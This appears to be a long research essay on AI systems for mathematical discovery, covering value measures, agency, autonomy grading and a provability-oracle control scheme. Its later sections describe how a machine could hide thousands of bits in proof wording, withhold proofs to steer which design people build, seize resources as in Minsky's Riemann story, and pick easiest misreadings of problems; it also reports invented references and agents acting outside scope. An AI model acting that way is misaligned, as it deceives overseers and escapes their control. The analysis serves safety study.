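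The value of a definition can also be hard to see when someone introduces it. Lakatos's students call a polyhedron "Eulerian" if $V - E + F = 2$. Euler's formula then holds for every Eulerian polyhedron by definition, so the theorem is worthless. But the blog essay *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the definition turned out to identify an important class, the polyhedra whose surfaces can be deformed into a sphere. The essay agrees that mathematicians can have good reasons to change which problems they treat as central, but it disputes Lakatos's view that proofs and refutations cause these changes. The connection between Fermat's equation and elliptic curves supports that objection, since no counterexample prompted it.

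### What mathematicians aim at

Judging one definition better than another requires some idea of what mathematics is for. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argues that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding and that theorems are a means to it. He criticises a popular picture in which mathematicians start with structures and axioms, face a list of precise questions, and look for deductions that answer them. This picture is close to given-theorem proving, and it doesn't explain where the questions come from.

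Thurston supports his view with his early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers. He quickly proved several major theorems, and within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it. Thurston thinks there were still plenty of good questions. He blames their leaving on his papers, which were hard for newcomers to learn from, and on his assumption that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject and earn credit for their own theorems.

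He also lists seven ways to think about the derivative, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed and the best linear approximation near a point. He observes that the differences between these ideas start to disappear once someone translates them into formal definitions. A formal library can therefore contain a correct definition but omit much of what makes the concept useful to people.

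Thurston had a stake in this argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that his essay, often quoted without this context, answered an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that had used his work as an example of the dangers of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others need. That is a fair warning about how much rigour most people need, but it still doesn't explain where questions come from.

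### Mathematics as a hypergraph

If Thurston is right, the value of a theorem depends partly on its readers. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, ask how much of that value might instead depend on the theorem's place in the structure of formal mathematics. They represent this structure as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges, called hyperedges, can join more than two points. This suits deductions because many of them need several premises. The points are all the statements that have proofs in some formal system, and each hyperedge leads from the premises of one deduction to its conclusion, for example from $A$ and $B$ to "$A$ and $B$". A proof is a part of the hypergraph that leads from axioms to a theorem.

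Almost everything in this hypergraph is worthless. Barkeshli and colleagues show why with what they call their silliest example. Start with $k$ true statements and join every pair with "and". Then join every pair of the new statements, and so on. Ignoring small factors, the numbers of statements are

$$k,\; k^2,\; k^4,\; k^8,\; \dots,\; k^{2^j} \text{ after } j \text{ steps.}$$

Ten statements become about $10^{32}$ after five steps of deduction. All of them are true and have short proofs, but none is worth knowing to someone who knows the original ten. Human mathematics is a tiny part of this hypergraph of deductions, and a machine that deduced statements at random would almost never come across it.

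### Measures of value

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an important theorem is one that is short to state but long to prove, because citing it saves so much work. Let $l(s)$ be the length of a statement $s$. The complexity of a proof $p$ is the total length of its statements, and $m(P)$ is the complexity of the simplest proof of $P$. The efficiency of $P$ is then

$$c(p) = \sum_{s \in p} l(s), \qquad m(P) = \min_{p} c(p), \qquad E(P) = \frac{m(P)}{l(P)}.$$

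Fermat's Last Theorem probably scores very well, since its statement fits on one line and every known proof is enormous.

By itself, though, this measure doesn't get rid of the "and" statements. Suppose $A$ and $B$ have length 10 and proofs of complexity 1,000, so each has efficiency 100. "$A$ and $B$" has length 21 and, if the proofs share nothing, complexity of about 2,021, so its efficiency is about 96. The score becomes sensible only if the machine measures proofs from the theorems already in its library. Once $A$ and $B$ are there, the proof of "$A$ and $B$" has complexity 41 and the efficiency drops to about 2. A computer can also calculate this version in principle, whereas no program can calculate $m(P)$ in general over the whole infinite hypergraph.

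For definitions and other abstractions, they use a formula from earlier work on program libraries. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a body of existing work and $A$ is a proposed abstraction, its utility is

$$U(A) = \mathrm{cost}(\mathcal{P}) - \mathrm{cost}(A) - \mathrm{cost}(\mathcal{P} \text{ rewritten using } A).$$

Suppose a 50-symbol passage occurs 100 times and a definition replaces each occurrence with 3 symbols. The utility is $5{,}000 - 50 - 300 = 4{,}650$. If the passage occurs only once, the utility is $50 - 50 - 3 = -3$, so the definition isn't worth having.

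This formula doesn't account for the extra options that every new definition gives the prover at each step. With ten possible moves at each step, a proof of twenty steps is one of $10^{20}$ possible sequences. If new definitions shorten the proof to twelve steps but increase the possible moves to thirty, there are about $5 \times 10^{17}$ sequences. With a hundred possible moves, the twelve-step proof is one of $10^{24}$. A library of definitions therefore has to be small as well as useful.

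Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, go further and argue that compressibility distinguishes human mathematics from formal mathematics as a whole. Their model is the decimal system. Writing a million in strokes takes a million symbols, but names for the powers of ten reduce this to seven digits. They prove that a few well-chosen names can produce exponential savings when the order of the symbols doesn't matter. When order matters and the symbols obey no further rules, even a much larger set of names shortens the hardest strings only by a constant factor.

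Mathlib looks more like the decimal system. Aksenov and colleagues found that a typical entry is about equally long however many layers of definitions lie beneath it. When they replaced every term with its definition, the length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest entry expands to about $10^{104}$ basic terms. This is good evidence that useful mathematics is highly compressible, but weaker evidence that compressibility makes mathematics useful, because people wrote Mathlib to be reused and it contains no worthless mathematics for comparison.

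### Ten criteria for autonomous discovery

Barkeshli and colleagues also propose ten criteria for a system that makes mathematical discoveries by itself:

1. It uses a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs, formal or informal, that others can verify.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
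5. It proposes new definitions.
6. It selects a few of its proposals as discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the selection, which may be scores such as $E$ or $U$.
8. It can produce a research programme, which takes taste and a sense of what is within reach.
9. Independent tests, including human evaluation, support its choices.
10. If it runs in a loop and adds its discoveries to its knowledge, it keeps making new ones without limit.

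A prover of given theorems needs little beyond the ability to write verifiable proofs.

Barkeshli and colleagues had three language models rate five older systems against the list. No model judged that any system fully met the criterion about research programmes. Fermat, the most recent system, did best overall. The researchers write that it scored highest on every criterion, but in their table Minimo, the self-play system, has better ratings for verifiable proofs. The ratings are only the opinions of language models, which often disagreed with one another.

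### Fermat and DreamCoder

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fermat, an environment in which a program builds a theory from a few starting concepts. At each step the program can make a definition, make a conjecture or send a conjecture to an automated prover. It makes each definition by applying one of nine fixed rules to earlier definitions. For example, one rule adds "there exists", turning "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there exists a $z$ such that $x$ times $z$ equals $y$", which means that $x$ divides $y$.

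Since the possibilities multiply quickly, a scoring function $I$ estimates how interesting each new item is and so guides what the program develops next. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues wanted a machine to write this function. In their method, EvoAbstract, a language model writes many short scoring programs, tests them in Fermat and writes variations on the best. From time to time it also extracts useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse. The aim is to find

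$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is 1 if step $t$ produces an item on a fixed list and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. For number theory, the list contained 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The table gives the average number of listed items found in a one-minute run.

| Scoring method | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
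|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Preference for items that take few steps to build | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Programs by GPT-4o without evolution, average | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Evolution without reusable pieces | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 |

Evolution clearly helped. The reusable pieces made little difference, and the gap between the last two rows is well within the variation between runs. Starting from basic arithmetic, the system found powers and prime numbers, but it rarely found the textbook's conjectures. By the time it had defined primes, its theory was often too large for it to do much with them.

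A different approach is to score abstractions by how much they compress. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a program of the same name that learns to write other programs, such as one that turns the list 1, 2, 3 into 2, 4, 6. In its "wake" phase it tries to solve such tasks with its current library. It then has two "sleep" phases. In one, it looks for pieces of code that its solutions have in common and adds the best to the library. In the other, it trains the neural network that guides its search, partly on tasks it has made up. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which adapts the method to descriptions of events, gives the quantity that the library should minimise as

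$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library}),$$

the length of the library plus the length of every solution written with it. A new entry has to save more than it costs, as in the formula for $U$. The later paper *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) warns that this rule can reject an abstraction that would generalise better to new tasks because it compresses the existing solutions less.

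### Is open-ended research just a larger optimisation problem?

One could object that none of this is really open-ended. A prover searches for a proof of a fixed target $T$, and a system like DreamCoder or EvoAbstract searches for a library, or a scoring function, that does best on a fixed measure $J$. The second search is larger, but in both cases people set the goal beforehand. If this is right, people could choose a good $J$ once and leave the rest to a system much like a theorem prover.

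The objection is correct about these systems. A more ambitious version of it comes from an idea that Barkeshli and colleagues discuss. One could reward a machine only for solving Diophantine equations, whose solutions must be whole numbers, or for proving that they have no solutions. Fermat's equation is one example. The goal would never change, but harder equations might keep requiring new theories indefinitely. A fixed goal can therefore lead to much creative mathematics. It would still favour theories that help with equations, and someone has to decide that equations are what matters.

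Nobody knows what the general measure $J$ should be. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge this and call rewarding exploration and new abstractions an open problem. Every measure so far is a proxy for mathematical value, and a search for the highest score tends to find cases where the proxy is wrong. Efficiency, for instance, would reward a statement of the trillionth decimal digit of $\pi$, because the statement is short and, as far as anyone knows, its proof needs an enormous calculation. Almost nobody wants to know that digit, and there are endless facts like it.

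Even when a measure of value is fairly accurate, most of the top-scoring statements can be worthless. Suppose, for illustration, that one statement in a million is valuable and always scores highly, while one worthless statement in a thousand also scores highly by mistake. Among a million candidates, about a thousand will then score highly, and only one of those will be valuable. A machine that learns from its scores could do worse, because it will produce more of whatever scores well. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a rough measure could still have the same top results as the ideal one if it has enough signal relative to noise. That is possible, but the required accuracy increases with the number of worthless candidates, and the "and" example shows how many there can be.

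In Fermat, the best scoring functions gave far too much weight to equality, which is useful early on, and the system filled its theories with redundant or vacuous statements. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues found this by reading the results. The reward couldn't have revealed the problem, because it was zero for everything outside a fixed list of targets. That list made the experiment measurable, but an excellent new concept would also have earned zero.

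Someone therefore has to look at what a measure selects and revise the measure, much as Lakatos's students revised their definition of "polyhedron" after seeing the picture-frame counterexample. A defender of the objection can reply that a machine could do the revising too, using a further measure $J'$ to judge which revisions are improvements, but $J'$ would be another proxy and would need the same supervision. Human judgement may also follow some fixed rule, but nobody can write that rule down, so nobody can give it to a machine as a target or check a result against it.

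A formal target statement is also a kind of proxy, because of the formalisation gap, but it is easier to check than $J$. An auditor can read the one statement before the search begins. To check $J$ in advance, an auditor would have to foresee how it will rank statements and definitions that nobody has thought of yet. In practice, people find many of the errors only after the machine has produced them, so they have to keep auditing for as long as the research continues.

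Barkeshli and colleagues also consider the possibility that no formula can pick out human mathematics from the hypergraph. Mathematics would then be more like art or engineering, shaped by human biology and life in a physical world. They suggest that a machine would have to understand people to discover such mathematics, and that it might have to grow up in the same world to understand them fully.

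## What agency means and which mathematical choices require it

Researchers define agency in several ways. By some definitions, a machine that proves the theorems people give it can be more agentic than one that chooses its own research questions, although the second sounds more like an agent.

### Three accounts of agency

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination, and a system can have each to a greater or lesser degree. Underspecification means that the system can accomplish a goal without being told how. Directness of impact means that its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness means that it acts as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning means that it makes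 decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

In their example of a literature review, someone using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and follows up the references. A more agentic system takes the topic and does all this itself. *The AI Agent Index (2025)* treats the same four characteristics as sources of risk. A chatbot often does harm only when someone acts on its output, such as by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agentic system can attack a website directly.

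By these criteria, AlphaProof has a good deal of agency in some respects. It receives a goal with no instructions for reaching it, pursues it persistently and makes long chains of dependent decisions. But its directness of impact is close to zero, because its actions only change lists of formulas. None of the four characteristics concerns who chose the goal, and in the definition of underspecification, operators or designers provide it.

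Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, the ability to run for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are autonomous in this sense, but they affect only the product they are making. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of an AI agent, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It proposes gradations for each and combines them into "agentic profiles". A profile suits the provers of 2026 better than a single score would. The program h1, for example, applies a very general language model to a very narrow task.

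The third account is a test rather than a list. According to Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, a system is an agent if it would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, once those actions had different effects. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. Because of ice, it slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of finding it are

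$$\text{right: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7, \qquad \text{left: } 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.3,$$

so it goes right. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may also produce a particular outcome very effectively, but it will not grow if the pipe gets wider. The mouse is an agent and the rock isn't.

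A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They reach the same conclusion about most policies learned by reinforcement learning and then frozen.

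A trained prover is partly like this. Once training stops, AlphaProof's network suggests the same tactics for a given state, even if the effects of those tactics change. However, the search around the network tries the suggestions in Lean and drops those that fail, and h1's language model uses Lean's error messages to revise its draft. If someone changed what the induction tactic did, both systems would soon behave differently. This shows that they respond to how their actions work inside Lean, but not whether they respond to anything outside it.

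Applying the test to a real system can be difficult. Ryan Carey, commenting on *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's forum summary of the paper, objects that one must first decide which parts of the system count as a policy and which as representations of its influence on the world. He asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, who worked on the paper, replies that repeated trials can supply a natural division. He thinks a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers, and would like a notion of "proper agents" that can adapt without a new round of evolution or design. Carey's objection seems right for a language model, because nobody can simply read off its internal representations, but the test is still useful as a question about behaviour.

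### Four separate questions

Between them, these accounts suggest four questions to ask about a mathematical machine:

1. Who sets the end?
2. How long are its plans, and how readily does it change them?
3. What can its actions affect?
4. Does its behaviour depend on outcomes beyond its output?

Questions 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Much of the internet's encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so a proof that some fast method of factoring works could do great damage. That damage counts as an answer to question 3, even though it would come through people who used the proof. Question 4 is whether the machine would have written something else if encryption had not relied on factoring. AlphaProof would not have, because its search uses no information about encryption. Kenton and colleagues propose distinguishing directed influence from incidental influence by whether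 a system would adapt in this way.

One could test a language model for it by giving the same target $T$ with two different accounts, $o_1$ and $o_2$, of what will happen after the model submits a proof. The results to compare are

$$\Pr(\text{output} \mid T, o_1) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(\text{output} \mid T, o_2).$$

The difference in outputs would have to make some outcome more likely, because language models also react to irrelevant changes in wording. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the model has no preference, because it might disbelieve both accounts or conceal its preference.

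### The Riemann machine and the list of conjectures

In a thought experiment credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, people ask a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and it seizes the world's resources to build computers for the job.

The target never changes in Minsky's story. The machine uses computers much as a prover uses lemmas, to make a proof more likely. AlphaProof has only mathematical means, whereas Minsky's machine can also buy, steal and do anything else within its power. Suppose the chance of a proof is 1 per cent with the computers it has and 3 per cent with a thousand times as many. A machine whose only goal is the proof will try to get the extra computers, because the harm to everyone else doesn't make a proof less likely. Kenton and colleagues mention the more general worry that agents with very different goals may all seek resources and try to preserve themselves,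 since both help with almost any goal.

The takeover story requires a machine that understands the world well enough to plan a takeover, can act in it, and chooses its actions for their effects there. AlphaProof meets none of these conditions. A general model with access to a computer's command line meets the first two to some degree, but we can tell whether it meets the third only from evidence about its behaviour. In 2026, agents with fixed tasks acted outside their permitted scope, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

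A program could invent conjectures, rank them by a scoring rule and write the ranking to a file. Fajtlowicz's Graffiti was close to this. Such a program picks its own targets, unlike Minsky's machine, but it has no long plans, can affect nothing except the file, and would write the same list even if nobody ever opened it. Mathematicians can ignore the list or work on its conjectures, as Fan Chung did with one of Graffiti's.

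The answer to question 4 can change even if the program still only writes a file. Chan and colleagues point out that some ways of training simple predictive algorithms can lead them to shift their users' interests instead of getting better at prediction. If someone trained the conjecture program on how often mathematicians took up its suggestions, it might learn to write conjectures that sounded exciting, or to draw the field towards questions it could produce easily. Its behaviour would then depend on what its readers did.

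| Machine | Who sets the end | Plans | What its actions can affect | Dependence on outcomes beyond its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | People | Long searches with backtracking | Lists of formulas | None |
| Minsky's machine | People | As long as the proof requires | Anything within its reach | Strong |
| The conjecture list | The program, using a rule that people wrote | Short | One file | None, unless training rewards it for readers' reactions |
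| A general model with a command line and a given theorem | People | Hours or days, with frequent revision | Files and programs on a computer | Unknown in general |

So choosing targets is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of agency that makes Minsky's machine dangerous. The second row also shows why saying that a machine "only proves what people ask" doesn't fully describe it.

### How researchers grade autonomy in mathematics

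Researchers have begun to grade how independently AI systems do mathematics, but their scales mostly measure how much of the work people do after someone has chosen the question.

The most detailed example concerns Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that works in ordinary mathematical language. One part writes a solution, another checks it for flaws and a third corrects it, until the checker accepts the result or the attempts run out. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) grade Aletheia's results on two axes. On the autonomy axis, H means that people produced the core mathematics, C that people and AI both made essential contributions, and A that the AI produced all the core content without essential human intervention. The other axis grades mathematical significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough).

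Their best autonomous result is a paper on eigenweights, constants that appear in certain formulas of arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had calculated some examples but had no general formula. Aletheia found one using algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to them. Gemini Deep Think, the model behind Aletheia, failed on the same requests when run without the surrounding agent and with similar total computation. Feng and colleagues grade the paper A2, essentially autonomous and publishable, and say that humans contributed only the exposition, "aside from posing the original questions".

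That exception includes many decisions. The project began when people put one family of eigenweights, whose values they already knew, into an internal benchmark. A model eventually solved it, and the mathematicians liked its proof better than their own, which encouraged them to ask Aletheia for the general case. They asked about one type of group and, after a correct answer, about a second and then a third. People noticed that the topic was promising for AI, divided it into parts and decided what to try next.

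Another project reverses the two gradings one might expect. Aletheia solved Erdős problem 1051, which concerns series built from the products $a_n a_{n+1}$ of neighbouring terms in a sequence. People extended the result to products of $d$ neighbouring terms and then asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Gemini Deep Think proposed giving each term its own exponent,

$$a_n^{w_0}\, a_{n+1}^{w_1} \cdots a_{n+d-1}^{w_{d-1}},$$

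and supplied an informal argument. People weakened one of the hypotheses and completed a rigorous proof. Feng and colleagues grade this paper C2. A machine helped to choose the statement here, yet the paper ranks as less autonomous than the one on eigenweights, for which people chose every question. The grading is consistent, because the scale measures who supplied the mathematics.

In a third case, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo asked Aletheia about an inequality for systems of particles. It gave them an outline with the main ideas and several key lemmas, and they worked out the proof. In places they kept only Aletheia's statements and proved them themselves. Aletheia thus chose statements for them to prove, but each was a subgoal of a problem they had set.

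Aletheia's attempt on 700 Erdős problems shows that a machine can also choose a target by accident. It returned 212 answers that it rated potentially correct, and mathematicians could judge 200 of them right or wrong.

| Result | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the thirteen, four are new results (two settle only part of a problem), four are results that Aletheia found independently but that were already in the literature, and five are published solutions it located. *From Solvers to Research* instead counts five apparently new solutions and eight from the literature. The new results were modest, and Feng and colleagues conclude that many of these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them.

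The 50 misreadings are more relevant here. Feng and colleagues report that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would immediately see that it wasn't intended. They compare this to other AI systems exploiting loopholes in their instructions. Anyone who answers an ambiguous question partly chooses the target by deciding what the question means. A formal target statement takes this choice away from the prover, though whoever writes the statement can still misread the question in the same way.

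A second scale measures how long the machine works between human decisions. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels. Level 0 uses no AI. At level 1 a chatbot answers questions, at level 2 it writes code or text, and at level 3 an agent carries out one task at a time. At level 4 the agent works through a programme of experiments or proof attempts for hours or days, recording its results and revising its plan. The team's longest session lasted more than 20 hours. The researcher still provides the question and initial plan, reviews the reports, adjusts the priorities and decides what deserves publication. Zimmer and colleagues say the researcher steers because research rarely pursues a fixed objective from the outset.

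King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise them. The robot scientist Adam did this in the 2000s, when it chose and physically carried out experiments on yeast genes. Adam formed its own hypotheses, but people had decided that it should study yeast genes. King thinks people are still better at finding questions that are important rather than merely tractable.

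None of these classifications extends to a machine that decides what its research is for. Some evidence from outside mathematics suggests that people keep the less specified choices for themselves even when they delegate heavily. *ZGCM-1 (2026)* describes a language model whose builders used AI agents throughout its development. Nine core contributors rated the agents' autonomy higher for experiments, monitoring and deployment than for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. This is a small sample of people judging their own project, but Zimmer and colleagues divide the work in much the same way.

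### Does open-ended research make a machine more agentic?

Goal selection and agency might still go together in practice. One argument is that open-ended research requires dividing effort among different lines of work over months or years, a standard of value that persists from one task to the next, and outside information, such as what others have proved and what they care about. A machine with long plans, a lasting goal and access to the outside world would have most of what people worry about in an agent.

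The first premise is true of ambitious research. Suppose one line of work yields a small result every week, while another yields nothing for two years and then, once its theory is ready, ten results a week. The second line overtakes the first within another twelve weeks, but a system that judges each line by last month's results will always drop it before the theory is ready. Present systems seem to handle such choices badly. *AI Mathematician (2025)* reports that its agent often kept exploring in one direction and proposed a series of similar conjectures, and Zimmer and colleagues warn that their system may pursue an unproductive direction for too long.

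However, the need for long plans doesn't cleanly separate proving given theorems from choosing what to prove. Archon worked for about 80 hours on a theorem whose statement never changed. Open-ended research can last for decades without anyone planning that far ahead. The work that led from the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about four decades, and mathematicians passed results to one another through publications. Machines that each work for a day could pass on results through a shared library, while people decided which lines of research to continue. That decision matters less when attempts cost as little as FAR's did.

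Dividing the work in this way does not guarantee that the whole system has little agency. Kenton's summary gives an example from reinforcement learning in which a critic predicts the reward from each possible action and an actor follows the critic's advice. Together they try to influence their surroundings, but an analysis that treats the actor as a passive mechanism, because it has no direct interest in the outside world, wrongly implies that the system does not. Similarly, a program that funded promising lines of research and the provers that carried them out could together pursue a long-term goal that none of them had individually.

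The second premise runs together two uses of a standard of value. Let $v(q)$ be the value that the standard assigns to a question or result $q$. A machine can use it to choose the best item from a set $Q$ of candidates, or to choose a plan $\pi$ that produces as much value as possible over time:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q \in Q} v(q), \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t v(q_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

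In the first use, a machine with three candidates worth 5, 8 and 6 picks the 8 and stops. In the second, suppose it can produce results worth 8 a day for thirty days, a total of 240. If it instead spends the first day obtaining another computer and then works twice as fast, the total is $29 \times 16 = 464$. The standard is the same in both cases, but in the second the machine favors getting another computer because it adds up future value and has a way to get one.

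STP's scoring rule resembles the first use, since it rates each conjecture by how the prover performs on it. EvoAbstract is closer to the second, because it selected scoring programs by the total reward they earned over a run. But its environment allowed only mathematical actions, so no plan could include a second computer. The second premise is therefore correct in that open-ended research needs a lasting standard. But that need does not by itself require a machine that acts to maximise the standard, because people can apply it to one batch of proposals at a time.

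A machine also needs outside information, because it cannot tell whether a result is new without checking the literature. Nine of Aletheia's thirteen correct answers to Erdős problems were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues found that their model tended to invent references when it had no internet access. After training with search tools, it usually cited real papers but sometimes attributed results to them that they didn't contain.

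However, a machine can receive information without having any way to act. People could put a copy of the literature on an isolated computer, update it every month and include their own ratings of recent conjectures. A mathematician can then test a claim by proof or calculation, but some sciences require experiments. Adam, for example, had to grow yeast to learn about its genes. So the third premise is considerably weaker for mathematics than for biology, at least if the mathematics doesn't depend on measurements of the physical world.

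Choices within research also differ in how much agency they need. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes work from 2021 in which a DeepMind neural network learned to predict some properties of knots from others. Its predictions led mathematicians to a new connection, which they then proved. The network made no plans and took no actions, yet it helped determine what they tried to prove. Comparing definitions takes more agency because a definition's value depends on later work, though a machine can estimate that value by testing each definition on many problems. A research programme needs someone to keep supporting work that has not yet produced useful results.

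Of these choices, revising the standard of value most clearly amounts to setting an end. A machine that picks its own conjectures and definitions still pursues people's ends if people revise that standard. If it revises the standard itself, based on what its earlier choices led to, it decides what counts as progress. It can do this without being able to affect anything outside its library.

Developers may nevertheless give research systems more ability to act than the mathematics requires. Chan and colleagues note strong economic and military incentives to build more agentic systems, and convenience is another reason. Zimmer and colleagues chose command-line agents because they are easy to use, work directly on local files and are easy to extend with new tools. An agent that can use the command line to read a paper or test a formula can also use it to do many other things. Their agents therefore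 run inside a container, a walled-off part of the computer, and the container, not the research question, limits what they can affect.

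## Would a machine that only proves given theorems be safe and useful?

Yudkowsky argues in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* that even a machine that only proves the theorems people give it would need further restrictions to be safe, and that these would remove most of the reasons for having it. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. The argument is written as a dialogue in which Alice proposes restrictions on a superintelligent AI and Bob looks for ways around them.

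### The provability oracle

Alice starts with an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its designers might fail to give it the goal of only answering questions. She moves it to a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, inside three layers of simulation. Bob says it could still manipulate the people who read its answers, and even if nobody told it about people, it might deduce a lot from its own code. So Alice limits the answers to a few bits and controls when they arrive. People could then ask which of two policies is better, but they couldn't trust the reply, because a machine with the wrong goals would name the policy that suited it.

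Her next proposal is the provability oracle. People choose a theorem in advance, and the machine looks for a proof from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. The proof goes to a checker, which outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees this might work but says the system is now useless.

The policy question and the provability oracle both produce one bit. The machine sets the bit itself when it answers the policy question, but with the oracle it can get a 1 only by supplying a valid proof. People can therefore trust a 1 even from a hostile machine, as long as the checker is sound. A 0 is much less informative, because the theorem may have no proof, or the machine may have failed to find one or withheld one it found.

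The end of the dialogue exists only as rough notes, so its premises need some reconstruction:

1. A machine that affects one bit per question, and cannot fake a 1, has almost no influence on the world.
2. Such a machine helps only people who already know which theorem they need.
3. People working on AI safety seldom know that.
4. A machine that suggests theorems to them has many ways to influence what they build.

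The second and third premises imply that the safe machine is of little use, and the fourth implies that the useful machine is not clearly safe. Ruling out the whole approach would also require showing that no arrangement between these two is both safe enough and useful enough.

### Counting the machine's choices

If a machine can choose freely among $k$ outputs, its choice carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. When the target has no proof, the checker outputs 0 whatever the machine does, so the machine has no choice of output. When there is a proof that the machine can find, it can submit the proof or withhold it, so it chooses between two outputs and its choice carries at most one bit.

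The timing of a proof can convey additional information. If the machine could submit its proof in any of 1,000 distinguishable seconds, or never, it would have 1,001 options and could convey about 10 bits. People can remove the extra bits by releasing every result at a fixed time, however early the proof arrives.

A machine that suggests which theorem to prove has much more choice. If it picks one of a million candidate statements, its choice carries about 20 bits. If it writes a 1,000-character statement itself, with two bits of real choice per character, its choice carries 2,000 bits.

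The provability oracle has a narrow output because people see only the checker's verdict. If people kept the proof, fixing the theorem in advance would not be enough to keep the output narrow. Suppose the proof has 7,000 lines, about as many as the longest proof by h1, and the machine can write each line in two equally valid ways, for instance by choosing between two names for a variable. It can then hide 7,000 bits in the proof, even though it had no part in choosing the theorem.

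| Arrangement | Outputs the machine can choose among | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One given theorem, result released at a fixed time | 2 | 1 |
| One given theorem, result at any of 1,000 times | 1,001 | about 10 |
| Twenty given theorems, results at fixed times | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| One suggestion from a million candidates | 1,000,000 | about 20 |
| One given theorem, with a 7,000-line proof that people keep | $2^{7000}$ | 7,000 |

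The provers of 2026 belong in the last row because people keep the proofs these provers write. The bits hidden in a proof are harmless if only a checker reads it, but people also study proofs for ideas and train new models on them.

The number of bits doesn't measure danger directly, because a single bit could settle a very important decision. But it does limit how much a machine can raise the chance of a bad result. Suppose that people draw up $k$ designs without the machine's help, and that each has a probability $p$ of a hidden flaw. The machine knows which designs are flawed, and its answers decide which one people build. It can get a flawed design built only if the list contains one, so

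$$\Pr(\text{people build a flawed design}) \;\leq\; kp \;=\; 2^b p,$$

where $b = \log_2 k$ is the number of bits. Each additional bit at most doubles the risk. If one design in a million has a hidden flaw, a machine with one bit can raise the risk to two in a million. With 20 bits the formula gives a limit above 1, which is no protection. Nobody knows $p$ for real AI designs, so the formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for certifying one.

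### Withholding proofs

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe but useless*, points out that an untrusted superintelligence could still strategically withhold an answer. Suppose engineers ask for a proof that design A meets their specification. If they don't get one, they ask about B, then C. All three designs meet the specification, but C has a flaw that the specification doesn't cover. By withholding the first two proofs and supplying the third, the machine chooses the design, even though every proof the checker accepts is valid.

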